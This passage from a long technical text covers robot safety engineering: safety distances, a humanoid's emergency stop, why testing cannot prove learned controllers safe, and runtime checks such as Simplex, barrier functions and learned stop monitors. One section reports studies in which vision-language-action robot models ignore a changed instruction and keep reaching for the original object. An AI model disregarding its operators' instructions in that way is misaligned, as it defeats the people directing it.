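T can grow as the machine ages. If worn brakes lengthen the stop to 0.5 seconds, the required distance rises to 0.93 m, but the curtain is still at 0.77 m. The curtain still detects people, but the robot stops too late, and neither the curtain nor the safety PLC will report a fault unless someone has set up a check on the stopping time. According to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from the safety equipment maker Pilz, engineers who measure the time on a new machine should use the longest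 of ten measurements. Pilz also explains that the 2024 edition of the standard replaces C with more detailed allowances, including one for factors such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes.

The new edition also covers hazards that move. Unlike a fixed arm, which has a known reach, a mobile robot can travel towards a person while it is stopping. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the British standards body's page on the new edition, lists a distance calculation for mobile machines among the main changes. The calculation adds the distance the machine can travel before it stops.

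### A robot that falls when it loses power

In August 2026, Ding and colleagues at Siemens in Princeton published a study of how far these methods can apply to a humanoid. They used a G1, a two-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree, in a work area of about 3 m by 1.5 m. The robot walked between two stations along a conveyor, picking up a one-inch cube at one and putting it down at the other. The conveyor enclosed most of the area, a light curtain guarded the open side, and there was an emergency stop button.

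Detection and evaluation were conventional. The curtain and the button fed a Siemens safety PLC, which sent its stop command by radio using PROFIsafe. But the system had no contactors. Software on the robot's computer received the message and commanded the walking controller to bring the robot to a balanced standstill. The controller then had to keep the robot standing until a person reset the system.

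Ding and colleagues call the difference from an ordinary machine the "fail-passive gap". A standing humanoid needs continuous energy and computation to stay safe, while an arm with its brakes on needs neither. Adding brakes to the humanoid's joints would not be enough, because a biped with locked legs can still topple over.

Stopping a legged robot more abruptly is not always safer, because a sudden halt can knock it off balance. The robot can stop quickly if both feet are on the ground, but if the command arrives while one foot is in the air, it generally has to finish the step first. The stopping time therefore depends on when someone breaks the beam, and engineers have to plan for the longest one.

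The standstill does not clearly match any of the stop categories. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1 and say that a firm classification needs more work on the robot's internal behaviour. But the robot stays powered while it stands, which looks more like category 2 under Siemens' definitions, and category 2 is not allowed for an emergency stop. If a fixed arm moves during a category 2 stop, the safety controller can cut its power, but doing the same to the humanoid would make it fall over.

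### What the humanoid's stopping time means for distance

The study breaks the humanoid's stop into stages. Some of the times come from data sheets or settings, and the others from measurements.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Safety input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Setting |
| Safety PLC runs its program | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
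| Radio message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms, with a watchdog limit of 192 ms | Measurement and setting |
| Robot's computer processes the message | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | Measurement from video |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which is the sum of the longest times in the table if the radio message takes 39 ms, the longest measured delay. But a message could take up to 192 ms before the watchdog intervenes, and they give this limit as the upper bound for the radio link. With 192 ms, the total is 11 + 10 + 40 + 192 + 20 + 1,000 = 1,273 ms, or about 1.27 seconds.

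At 1,600 mm/s, a person walks about 1.8 m in the shorter time and 2.0 m in the longer, not counting C. The arm in the earlier example needed 0.64 m. Nearly all of the difference comes from the last stage, in which the robot stops walking, so a faster PLC or radio would hardly help.

Both distances are large for this cell. If the curtain runs along a 3 m side, the cell is only 1.5 m deep behind it, so even a robot against the far edge would be too close, and the curtain would have to stand well outside the work area. If it runs across a 1.5 m side, the robot would have to stay in the far 1.2 m of the cell, or the far 1.0 m with the longer time. Either arrangement gives up much of the space that a humanoid is supposed to save.

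The robot may also be walking towards the curtain. Suppose it moves at 0.5 m/s, keeps that speed for the first 0.27 seconds and then slows evenly to a halt over one second. It covers almost 0.4 m, which raises the distance from 2.0 m to about 2.4 m. Ding and colleagues therefore limit the robot's speed and where it may walk to, but they have not yet measured how its stopping distance varies with speed.

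The risk of a robot falling needs to be addressed separately, because ISO 13855 excludes risks from "gravity falls" from its scope (ISO, 2024). A light curtain at the calculated distance protects people from a robot that stops as intended, but not necessarily from one that topples towards them.

### Twelve successful stops and a missing failure rate

Ding and colleagues tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety PLC. They switched off the radio access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its network cable and stopped the PLC, each in three separate trials. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not fall.

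The watchdog worked as intended under four different faults, which is encouraging. However, the slowest trial took a little longer than the 1.27 seconds calculated above, even though nobody had to break a light beam first, so 1.27 seconds is not a safe upper limit. Twelve trials are also very few. A robot that fell in 20% of stops would still have about a 7% chance of completing all twelve without falling.

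The trials can't supply the dangerous failure rate that the safety calculation needs for the robot's part of the stop. In the Siemens example, the two contactors contribute 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. In the humanoid cell, the radio reception, the robot's computer and the walking controller take their place, and nobody has established a rate for these. Without it, neither the total failure rate nor the performance level can be calculated for the whole stop, and Ding and colleagues do not claim a performance level.

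If detection and evaluation were as good as in the Siemens example, they would use up about 0.6 × 10⁻⁸ of the 10⁻⁷ per hour that PL e allows. By a rough calculation, the robot's part could then fail at most about once in 1,200 years for PL e, or once in 115 years for PL d. These failures would include every time the robot kept walking or fell over because of a software fault, a lost sensor signal or a motor at its limit.

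Another problem is that Siemens' software, which gives the robot a standard industrial interface for receiving the stop command, runs on an ordinary computer without a safety rating. A certified computer would receive the command more reliably, but the robot's balancing would still be unproven. Researchers are also training software to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely, but a learned prediction does not by itself provide a failure rate.

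The part outside the robot is better understood, but the study has not settled that either. The reliability figures come from the Siemens example, and the team has not yet recalculated them for the curtain, modules and PLC in this cell. Siemens also sells most of that equipment. None of this weakens the main finding, which works against a quick sale.

For now, a factory that wants humanoids near people has to limit the robots' speed, keep people far enough away and plan for falls. Ding and colleagues suggest physical protection against a falling robot. A plant could also choose a robot on a wide, wheeled base, which stays upright without power, so contactors can cut its power as they do on any other machine.

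### What a safe stop does not do

Suppose a plastic bag drifts through the light curtain of the bracket cell at two in the morning. The robot stops and stays stopped until the safety PLC is reset. The safety function has worked as designed, but unless somebody has connected its status to an alarm, the planner won't find out until seven, when there are 150 brackets instead of 400.

Restarting can also cause problems. Ding and colleagues note that a stop during handling may leave the workpiece in an uncertain position. In the bracket cell, the blank may have slipped in the gripper. The purpose of the reset is to confirm that nobody is inside the cell, so the person who presses it checks for people and may not look at the blank. If the blank has slipped and nobody notices, the robot loads it crookedly and the mill cuts it in that position.

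Milling the wrong brackets does not trigger a safe stop, however reliable the safety function is. Someone could end the job by pressing the emergency stop button, but only if they knew the job was wrong.

Stopping a robot and finding out what it has done are separate tasks, even when someone is hurt. In 1979, a robot arm that retrieved parts at a car plant struck and killed a worker, the first robot-related death in the United States. According to Layne, the robot carried on working, and nobody found the worker for 30 minutes. A light curtain would probably have stopped the arm, but someone would still have needed an alarm, or another reason to go and look, to discover what had happened.

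## Why testing cannot establish the safety of a learned controller

Ding and colleagues could not calculate a dangerous failure rate for the whole stop because they had no such rate for their humanoid's walking controller. Testing the controller long enough to show a rate as low as machinery safety requires would take thousands of machine-years, and the result would hold only for the version tested, under conditions like those of the test.

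### Random faults and built-in faults

Engineers can measure a contactor's failure rate because its contacts wear with use. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the start, as Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Suppose the bracket cell's program divides by the number of blanks left in the tray. It works until the tray is empty, and it fails every time that happens.

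A gap in the training data has much the same effect. If the data contained no blank lying on its edge, every robot that runs the model may grip every such blank badly.

Engineers call these faults systematic, but *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) argues that probability still applies to them, because nobody knows which situations will trigger a fault or when they will arise. If the robot fails whenever a blank lies on its edge, and one blank in 10,000 does, it will fail about once in 10,000 blanks. This rate depends on the plant as well as the controller. If a new supplier's blanks land on edge once in 50, failures become 200 times as frequent, although the robot is unchanged. Engineers have a formula for how much sooner a contactor will fail under heavier use, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that for software, a clean record in one setting is usually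 weak evidence about another, even a similar one.

### What conventional assurance relies on

Because failure rates for software are so hard to measure, safety standards set detailed requirements for how people write it. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, validating software means confirming that it meets a written specification of its safety requirements. For the sensor-corrected robot, one requirement might be to stop if the correction exceeds 20 mm. A reviewer can trace this requirement to a line of code and a test. If someone later changes it to 15 mm, the reviewer can see which other lines depend on the limit.

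A trained network has no equivalent of that line. Its engineers can write "grip the blank securely", but they cannot specify in pixels what a blank looks like, so most of the specification consists of recorded grasps. If they retrain the network to handle blanks standing on edge, nearly all its internal numbers may change slightly, and the robot may get worse at gripping blanks it used to grip well.

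The conventional approach also has weaknesses. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) find it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still do not agree on how reliable a system is if its makers followed the recommended practices. Those practices remove faults without measuring how many remain. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recommends statistical testing, most strongly for SIL 4, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. For a learned controller, engineers have less evidence from sources other than testing, so they must rely on testing more.

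### The rule of three

Suppose a robot has an unknown probability p of failing at each attempt, and it completes N independent attempts without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^N. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

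p ≈ 3 ÷ N

If a robot completes 300 grips without a failure, the rule of three lets engineers say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 1% of grips. Similarly, T hours without a failure give an upper bound of 3 ÷ T failures per hour at the same confidence level.

A safety function at PL e may have at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need 3 ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 30 million failure-free hours, or 3,425 machine-years. A hundred robots running day and night would take 34 years. For PL d, which allows ten times as many failures, they would take more than three years. If one failure occurs during the PL e test, the required time rises to about 4.7 ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 47 million hours.

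The test hours are also evidence about only one version of the model in full. If engineers retrain it every month, they would have to collect all 30 million hours again within each month, which would take about 41,000 robots. After a small update, the old hours still provide some evidence, but how much depends on whether the update made anything worse, and engineers cannot determine that by inspecting the network's weights.

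Butler and Finelli made this argument for aircraft, where the target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. With ten systems on test, the first failure would take 114,000 years on average to appear. They also considered whether engineers could reach the target by finding and repairing faults. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Retraining after each failure is similar, but it can more easily introduce new faults.

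Littlewood and Strigini (1993) independently reached much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They accepted that engineers could combine tests with other evidence, such as good design practice, but thought the combined evidence would often fall short by several orders of magnitude.

### What the factory trials can support

The cable-soldering cell that Kim and colleagues built failed in 2 of 324 operations (0.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 2.2%). A plant can use this range to plan inspections, since a night of 500 operations might produce anywhere from zero to about eleven bad joints.

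These were quality failures, however, and they provide almost no information about injuries. If nobody was hurt during the run of 5 hours and 10 minutes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.58 injuries per hour, or one every hour and three-quarters. The cell is surely far safer than that because its movements are slow and it has a collision stop, but the trial was too short to show this.

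The humanoid's 12 successful stops are too few for the approximation, so the equation must be solved exactly, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%. Even this bound holds only if later stops resemble the 12 trials, all of which involved a lost connection to the safety PLC.

### Changed cameras, lighting and objects

Recent tests of vision-language-action models show how much the assumption of similar conditions matters. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects on a table.

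Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such models in *LIBERO-Plus*, changing one condition at a time, such as the camera position, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. The table shows success rates for two of those models and for two others tested on the same kinds of change. The results for ABot-M0 come from *RoboSeed* (2026). Those for ΔWAM, which also learns to predict how a scene will change, come from *ΔWAM* (2026).

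| Condition changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 96.8% | 98.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60.8% | 96.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 83.9% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 94.9% | 86.8% |

All four models look almost equally good in the first row. Testing only under the original conditions would not have revealed that π0 succeeded in just 7% of trials from a different starting pose.

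Newer models handle some changes better. Changing the starting pose hardly affects ΔWAM, and *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 98.3% under changed lighting. Changes in camera position remain difficult. The best competitor in ΔWAM's comparison reached about 76% when the camera moved. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost only 1.6 points when the lighting changed but fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. In a factory, a cleaner could shift a camera in a similar way by knocking its bracket.

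Fei and colleagues found that several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target was in a new place, which suggests that the models had partly memorised positions. ΔWAM succeeded in 58.4% of trials with a changed layout.

Tests on real robots are smaller but support the same conclusion. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot with an unfamiliar camera position handled a headphone stand correctly in 5 of 30 trials, and in 14 of 30 after better training. The improved method succeeded in all 30 trials with a laptop lid, but by the reasoning above that still allows a failure rate of almost 10%. *WLA³* (2026) reports an average of 81.9% over six tasks with unfamiliar placement, lighting and backgrounds, against about 66% for π0.5. Robot time is expensive, which keeps such samples small. *VLA-REPLICA*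 (2026) reports over 800 trials but only one per model for each variant of a task, and one success in one trial rules out only failure rates above 95%.

### Robots that ignore a changed instruction

The models apparently tolerate new wording because they have learned to work out the task from the scene, not because they understand language well. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks.

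In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name a different object, which the robot could see and reach. In simulation, four models went for the original object in 87% to 98% of trials and for the requested one in at most 13%. On real robots, π0.5 went for the original object in 81% of trials and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 in 94%.

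The models had registered the new word. The researchers could identify the object named in the instruction from the models' internal signals with high accuracy, but this information had little influence on the movement. Checking that a model has registered an instruction would therefore not show that the robot will follow it.

If the bracket plant switched to hinges, such a robot might keep picking up bracket blanks, and its record of successful grips would still look excellent. This kind of error is more likely to spoil a night's production than to hurt anyone, and training with several instructions for each scene might prevent it. These tests do not cover narrow controllers, such as those that solder motor cables, but they show that a success rate of 95% or more can depend on details that nobody thought to vary.

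### Why a second copy adds so little

Engineers protect against a failing contactor by adding a second one. How much a second learned controller would help depends on whether the two fail independently. Suppose each controller fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years, and either can stop the robot. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours.

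As with two contactors, causes that disable both channels limit the benefit of adding a second. If these shared causes account for 10% of failures, a conservative figure for hardware, the pair's failure rate is at least 10⁻⁶ per hour. Two copies of the same model may share nearly all their failures, because both have the same gaps in their training and receive the same image. The pair's rate then stays close to the single-channel rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. A second copy still helps if a computer fails or a cable breaks. Some models start from random noise, so two copies may move slightly differently, but neither has learned how to grip a blank on its edge.

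Using different programs is better, but they can still fail on the same inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and each version ran on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because people find the same parts of a problem hard. The four models that Jiang and colleagues tested differ considerably in design, yet they mostly chose the same wrong object, so a majority vote would usually have sent the robot to it too. All four had learned from scenes that were each paired with one target, so using different designs may not help much unless the training data are diverse too.

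Testing cannot easily show how independently two versions of a program fail. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. After a century of testing, engineers would most likely have seen no joint failure and might conclude that the programs were independent. If they did, their estimate of the joint failure rate would be about a thousand times too low.

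### Fleets, simulators, proofs and narrower conditions

Ten thousand robots would accumulate 30 million hours in about four months, so a popular model could reach that total. But the robots would all have to run the same version under similar conditions, and someone would have to notice every dangerous failure, since an unnoticed one would be counted as a success. Hours in an empty building are also weak evidence of how the robot behaves near people, and people would have to work beside the first robots before there was data on whether that was safe.

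Experience can still reduce doubt. Strigini (2025) gives an example about aircraft in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*. Suppose 90% of newly certified types have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but 10% have one in 100. A passenger on a new type then faces an accident risk of up to about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the chance that the certification was wrong. A thousand flights without an accident would nearly rule out a rate of one in 100. They would be only weak evidence against a rate of one in 100,000, because a type with that rate would probably also complete a thousand flights safely.

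Simulation is faster still. A thousand simulated robots running at 100 times normal speed would complete 30 million hours in under two weeks. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but point out that the main doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the software that judges each result. If the simulator never shows a plastic bag drifting in front of the camera, running it longer will not reveal how the robot would react to one.

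Simulation is most convincing for slow decisions. Suppose a learned optimiser changes one set point a day. A limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour allows 2.4 dangerous decisions in a million, so engineers need about 1.25 million simulated tests without a dangerous decision. At a tenth of a second each, these take about 35 hours. Butler and Finelli noted this exception but thought it irrelevant to the fast controllers they were considering. It could matter in a factory, provided the simulated plant responds like the real one.

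Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a range, instead of testing a sample of inputs. Suppose one unit of a small network multiplies the pressure error by 0.5, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. For any error from 0 to 10 bar, its output must lie between 0 and 4. A verification program calculates such ranges layer by layer until it has a range for the valve command. If that whole range is within the permitted limits, no pressure error from 0 to 10 bar, tested or not, can produce a forbidden command.

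The calculated ranges become looser with each layer, so the program often has to treat "zero" and "above zero" as separate cases for each unit. With 300 such units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, although good methods rule out most of them early. Researchers have proved useful properties of networks with a few hundred units, but OpenVLA has 7 billion internal numbers. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists guarantees for a robot's whole sequence of movements among the open problems. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that formal methods are practical only for systems designed with verification in mind, which here would mean a small network with a few well-understood inputs.

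A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down. Engineers can state that a valve command must stay below a limit, but they have no formula for "this image shows a bracket blank". If the pressure sensor sticks at 60 bar while the actual pressure falls, the clamp can slip even though the proof about the valve command still holds.

Restricting the operating conditions is the most practical of these replies. A plant can bolt the camera down, enclose the lights, accept one type of blank and start the robot from the same pose every time. This removes many of the changes that caused trouble in the robustness tests and makes past results a better guide to future ones. However, the restrictions must also hold while the plant is unattended, so something must detect a loose camera or an unfamiliar blank. The rule of three also still applies, so 300 operations without a failure in a restricted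 cell still give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate.

That bound may be good enough if the learned controller does not have to protect anyone. Butler and Finelli saw only two options for life-critical software, accepting a reliability low enough to test or giving up on measuring it, and they liked neither. A factory can often choose the first by leaving protection to a fence, a light curtain and contactors. The learned controller then only has to solder well enough to be worth running, and the motor cell can complete 300 operations in less than five hours.

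## Placing fixed checks around a learned controller

A fence and a light curtain protect people whatever the learned controller does, but they don't protect the machine, the product or someone who has to work inside the fence. To protect those, engineers can add a runtime check, a separate component that tests the controller's commands during operation and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. At Joo and Kim's dry-air plant, a fixed layer screened the AI agents' commands in this way. The learned controller can then be as complex as the job needs, because protection depends on a smaller component that engineers can specify, test and sometimes prove correct.

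### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call the usual arrangement Simplex. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on a running system. A learned controller is much like untried software. Simplex adds a fallback controller simple enough to trust, a monitor that tests the learned controller's commands, and a rule for switching between the two controllers.

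Suppose a driverless cart brings blanks to the bracket cell. A learned controller sets its acceleration ten times a second, and the fallback simply brakes at 2 m/s² until the cart stands still. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The learned controller outputs a command, such as an acceleration of 1.5 m/s².
2. The monitor predicts the cart's position and speed after a tenth of a second of that command.
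3. The monitor calculates whether the fallback could still stop the cart from there before it hits anything.
4. If it could, the cart carries out the command. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

A cart braking at a rate a from a speed v needs v² ÷ 2a to stop. If a is 2 m/s², a cart moving at 1.3 m/s needs 0.42 m, so it can still stop within 0.5 m of free floor. But if the controller commands an acceleration of 1.5 m/s², a tenth of a second later the cart will be moving at 1.45 m/s and will need 0.53 m to stop, with only 0.36 m left. The fallback therefore has to take over before the cart carries out this command. A monitor that checked only the current position and speed would allow the command, and by the next cycle the cart could no longer stop in time.

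The switching rule must also specify when the learned controller regains control. If that happens as soon as the cart is safe, the cart may lurch between braking and accelerating. Engineers can require some extra distance first or have a person restart the cart, though in an empty building the second option could leave the cart idle until morning.

With this arrangement, the learned controller can output any command and the cart will still stop in time, provided that the monitor, the fallback, the brakes and the distance sensor work. Engineers no longer need 30 million hours of testing to show that the network never drives into an obstacle. But they do have to make sure that the network cannot disable the monitor, for instance by using up the memory of a shared computer.

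### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the whole command even when a small correction would be enough. A control barrier function allows the small correction. It is a number h, calculated from the machine's state, that is zero or positive as long as the machine is safe. To keep h from falling below zero, engineers limit how fast it may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. While h is large it may fall quickly, but as it approaches zero it has to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. In every cycle, a program solves a small optimisation problem:

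choose u to minimise (u − u_L)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

The learned controller issues the command u_L, and the machine carries out the command u. If u_L meets the condition, u is the same as u_L. Otherwise, u is the command nearest to u_L that meets the condition.

For the cart, let d be the free distance ahead. The highest speed from which it can stop within that distance is √(2ad), which for 0.5 m and 2 m/s² is √2, or 1.41 m/s. A suitable barrier function is the margin below that speed, h = √(2ad) − v. As the cart moves forward, d shrinks and the speed limit falls with it, so the condition on the acceleration u works out as:

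u ≤ γh − av ÷ √(2ad)

The table shows the result when the learned controller commands 1.5 m/s² with 0.5 m of free distance and γ is 5 per second.

| Cart's speed | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | 0.81 m/s | 3.22 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.41 m/s | 0.66 m/s² | 0.66 m/s² |
| 1.3 m/s | 0.11 m/s | −1.27 m/s² | Brake at 1.27 m/s² |
| 1.41 m/s | 0 | −2 m/s² | Brake at 2 m/s² |

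Even in the last row, the cart can brake as hard as required. This depends on choosing h well, which is usually the hard part. If the engineers had used the free distance d as h, the condition would have become v ≤ γd, which allows 2.5 m/s at half a metre, even though the cart needs 1.56 m to stop from that speed.

The calculation also assumes that the brakes respond at once. With a reaction delay of 0.2 s, the cart travels 0.2v before it starts to slow down, so the safe speed has to satisfy:

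0.2v + v² ÷ (2 × 2) ≤ 0.5

This lowers the limit from 1.41 to 1.07 m/s. A cart moving at 1.3 m/s, which the formula without the delay allows, would cover 0.26 m before braking and hit the obstacle at about 0.85 m/s.

The check itself can add to the delay. Li and colleagues point out that a correct safety decision can still come too late to help. If the check takes another 0.1 s, the highest safe speed drops to 0.94 m/s, so a more thorough check may protect people less well than a cruder, faster one.

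The formula also needs an accurate distance. If the sensor shows 0.6 m when the obstacle is 0.5 m away, the filter will allow 1.55 m/s, and the cart will hit the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s even if the program is correct and the brakes respond instantly. Engineers can subtract a known error in advance. With an allowance of 0.1 m, the limit at a displayed 0.5 m would be 1.26 m/s. A fixed allowance doesn't help if the sensor sticks, as the tank gauge did at Buncefield. It also makes sense to give the check its own sensor, because a dirty lens on a shared sensor could mislead both the learned controller and the check.

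### Screening requests to a process plant

Chemical plants have a similar problem with optimisation software, which may run outside the control system or even outside the plant. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, designed NAMUR Open Architecture to address this. The existing control system, or core process control, stays as it is. Data leaves it through a data diode, which is a one-way connection. Anything that comes back has to pass a procedure called verification of request, described in NAMUR's recommendation NE 178. The aim, according to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*, is to pass the software's recommendations back largely automatically without endangering the plant.

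Pakala and Diedrich, in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, work through the procedure for a water tank with a fill valve and a drain valve. A program outside core control sends a request to close the fill valve.

| Step | What happens | Water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | The system checks who is asking | The program presents a certificate |
| Verification | The system tests the request against the plant owner's true-or-false rules | The program may ask only to open or close the filling valve |
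| Mapping | The system translates the request into a setting of particular equipment | Valve 0041, closed |
| Acceptance | The system checks whether the plant is ready, including any staff who must be present | No staff needed |
| Mapping verification | The system checks whether the change makes sense at this moment | The water must be above the midpoint of its permitted range |

The system checks the water level because the tank may run low if the filling valve stays closed. Suppose the permitted range is 20 to 80 cm. The system will accept a request at 55 cm and refuse the same request at 45 cm. A list of permitted valve commands could not make that distinction. If a request changes several settings and one of the changes is impossible, the system rejects the whole request.

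Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, count a sixth step, propagation, which passes the mapped request on towards core control. They object that Pakala and Diedrich's design assumes a server with complete knowledge of the plant, which could expose confidential information. Most working systems are proprietary products from suppliers such as ABB and Emerson, so Zhao and colleagues built one that runs on a single computer at the plant. It is meant to catch malformed or empty requests, settings that don't exist, values outside the permitted range and requests that need a staff member who is absent. Someone at the plant still has to write the rules, and a bad request gets through if the rule that would catch it is missing.

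Verification of request improves a plant's records more than it improves human awareness. The system timestamps and stores every request and reply, so an engineer can later trace why a valve closed. But according to Pakala and Diedrich, who worked from a draft of NE 178, plants are meant to automate the acceptance step and keep people out of it. Zhao and colleagues consider it an advantage that operators no longer have to deal with the requested changes. A plant could therefore accept a dozen sensible requests overnight without anyone knowing until they read the log.

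Fixed checks can also let unwise requests through if each one looks plausible, such as an optimiser's requests to lower the clamp pressure by one bar a week. To catch the gradual drop, the engineers would need a rule about the total change, like the one in Joo and Kim's layer.

### Learned monitors for machines that are hard to calculate

The cart moves in a straight line, so one short formula describes how it stops. The humanoid robot G1 has 29 joints, and calculating exactly when it can stop safely is impractical. Engineers can instead use a simplified formula that treats the robot as a weight balanced on a single massless leg. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* tested one such formula, which performed poorly. It scored 0.746 at telling whether the robot could stop from a given state, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its false-positive rate was 82.5%,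 which presumably means that it approved most of the stops that would have failed.

The learned monitor in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) did much better. It approved 31 of 797 stops that would have failed (3.9%) and refused 1,491 of 15,364 that would have succeeded (9.7%). Combining it with the formula did not improve the results. Engineers can fully understand the formula, but it is too crude for this robot, and the accurate monitor is another neural network.

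*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build such a monitor. The researchers had a G1 pick up an object from a conveyor, walk to another place and put it down. They recorded the robot's state at many moments, loaded each state into a simulator and started the fallback controller, which is meant to bring the robot to a stable upright stance. If the simulated robot got there without a fall, a collision or an overextended joint, they labelled the state safe. They then trained a neural network to estimate the likelihood of a safe stop from the state alone. In use, the monitor would start the fallback whenever that likelihood fell too low, before anyone had pressed a button.

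Most states a robot encounters are easy to classify, so the researchers took more samples where the network's errors were largest. With about 7,300 labelled states, the network recognised 87.9% of the unsafe ones. With a similar number of evenly spaced samples, it recognised 78.3%, and with about 12,600 it recognised 89.2%.

The unsafe states occurred mainly while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, and seldom while walking. The fallback controller moves the arms to a set position without information about the surroundings, so the upper body could hit something while the legs stood still. A fallback that took the conveyor into account might remove many of these states, and would probably help more than a better monitor.

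Sun and colleagues could make the monitor more or less cautious by moving its threshold. The table shows the results in simulation.

| Setting | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| | 98.4% | 78.6% |
| | 96.5% | 88.3% |
| | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| | 89.1% | 96.8% |
| Least cautious | 81.5% | 98.9% |

At the most cautious setting, the monitor would trigger a stop in 38% of safe states. On recordings of five new runs with the physical robot, it correctly classified 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones. These percentages do not translate directly into stops per hour, because one false alarm usually covers many similar moments in a row. But a robot that may have to stop in 30% of safe states will not get much work done. Engineers could require several bad estimates in a row before the robot stops, but it would then react more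 slowly.

### Why 99% accuracy is not a safety rating

The requirements of SIL 2 depend on how often a safety function is needed. A function needed less than once a year, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, must work at least 99% of the times it is needed. For a function in frequent use, SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Sun and colleagues argue that the monitor meets SIL 2 because it recognises over 99% of unsafe states. Their argument fails for a robot that works all day, because the monitor has to judge the robot's state continuously and so the hourly limit applies.

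Suppose the robot enters an unsafe state once an hour. A monitor that detects 99.4% of unsafe states will miss roughly one a week if the robot runs day and night. A miss would hurt someone only if a person were close by and the robot stopped or fell at that moment. Even so, misses would be about 6,000 times as frequent as the failures that SIL 2 permits.

More testing would not easily close this gap. By the rule of three, engineers would need to test about 3 million unsafe states without a miss, and the simulator would have to be right about each one. The conditions would also have to stay the same. When Sun and colleagues gave the simulated floor more grip, the share of unsafe states that the monitor recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot began to trip over its feet when it stopped. Laying a rubber mat beside a plant's conveyor might have a similar effect.

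Three of the Siemens researchers who worked on the monitor reached a more careful conclusion five months later. In their study of the humanoid's emergency stop, Ding and colleagues described the monitor's output as a probabilistic confidence, not a certifiable guarantee. They likewise left their own robot's obstacle stop, which uses an onboard laser scanner, out of the safety argument. It may well prevent collisions, but nobody had established its reliability.

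Fixed checks also have uncertainties, such as the braking rate of a cart with worn tyres, but engineers can measure that rate every month and calculate failure rates for the sensor and the relay. In a learned monitor, the largest source of error is the model itself, and no such figure exists for it.

### What needless stops cost

Kim and colleagues built a motor cell that provides a rare factory measurement of this cost. Its learned safety monitor divides the surrounding space into 5 cm cubes and estimates which contain something other than the robot. The robot stops if more than 0.1% of the stop zone is occupied. A slow-down zone extends 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table.

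The team recorded the scanner data and the robot's movements while the cell made ten motors with workers nearby. They then replayed the recording under different rules and added up the delays.

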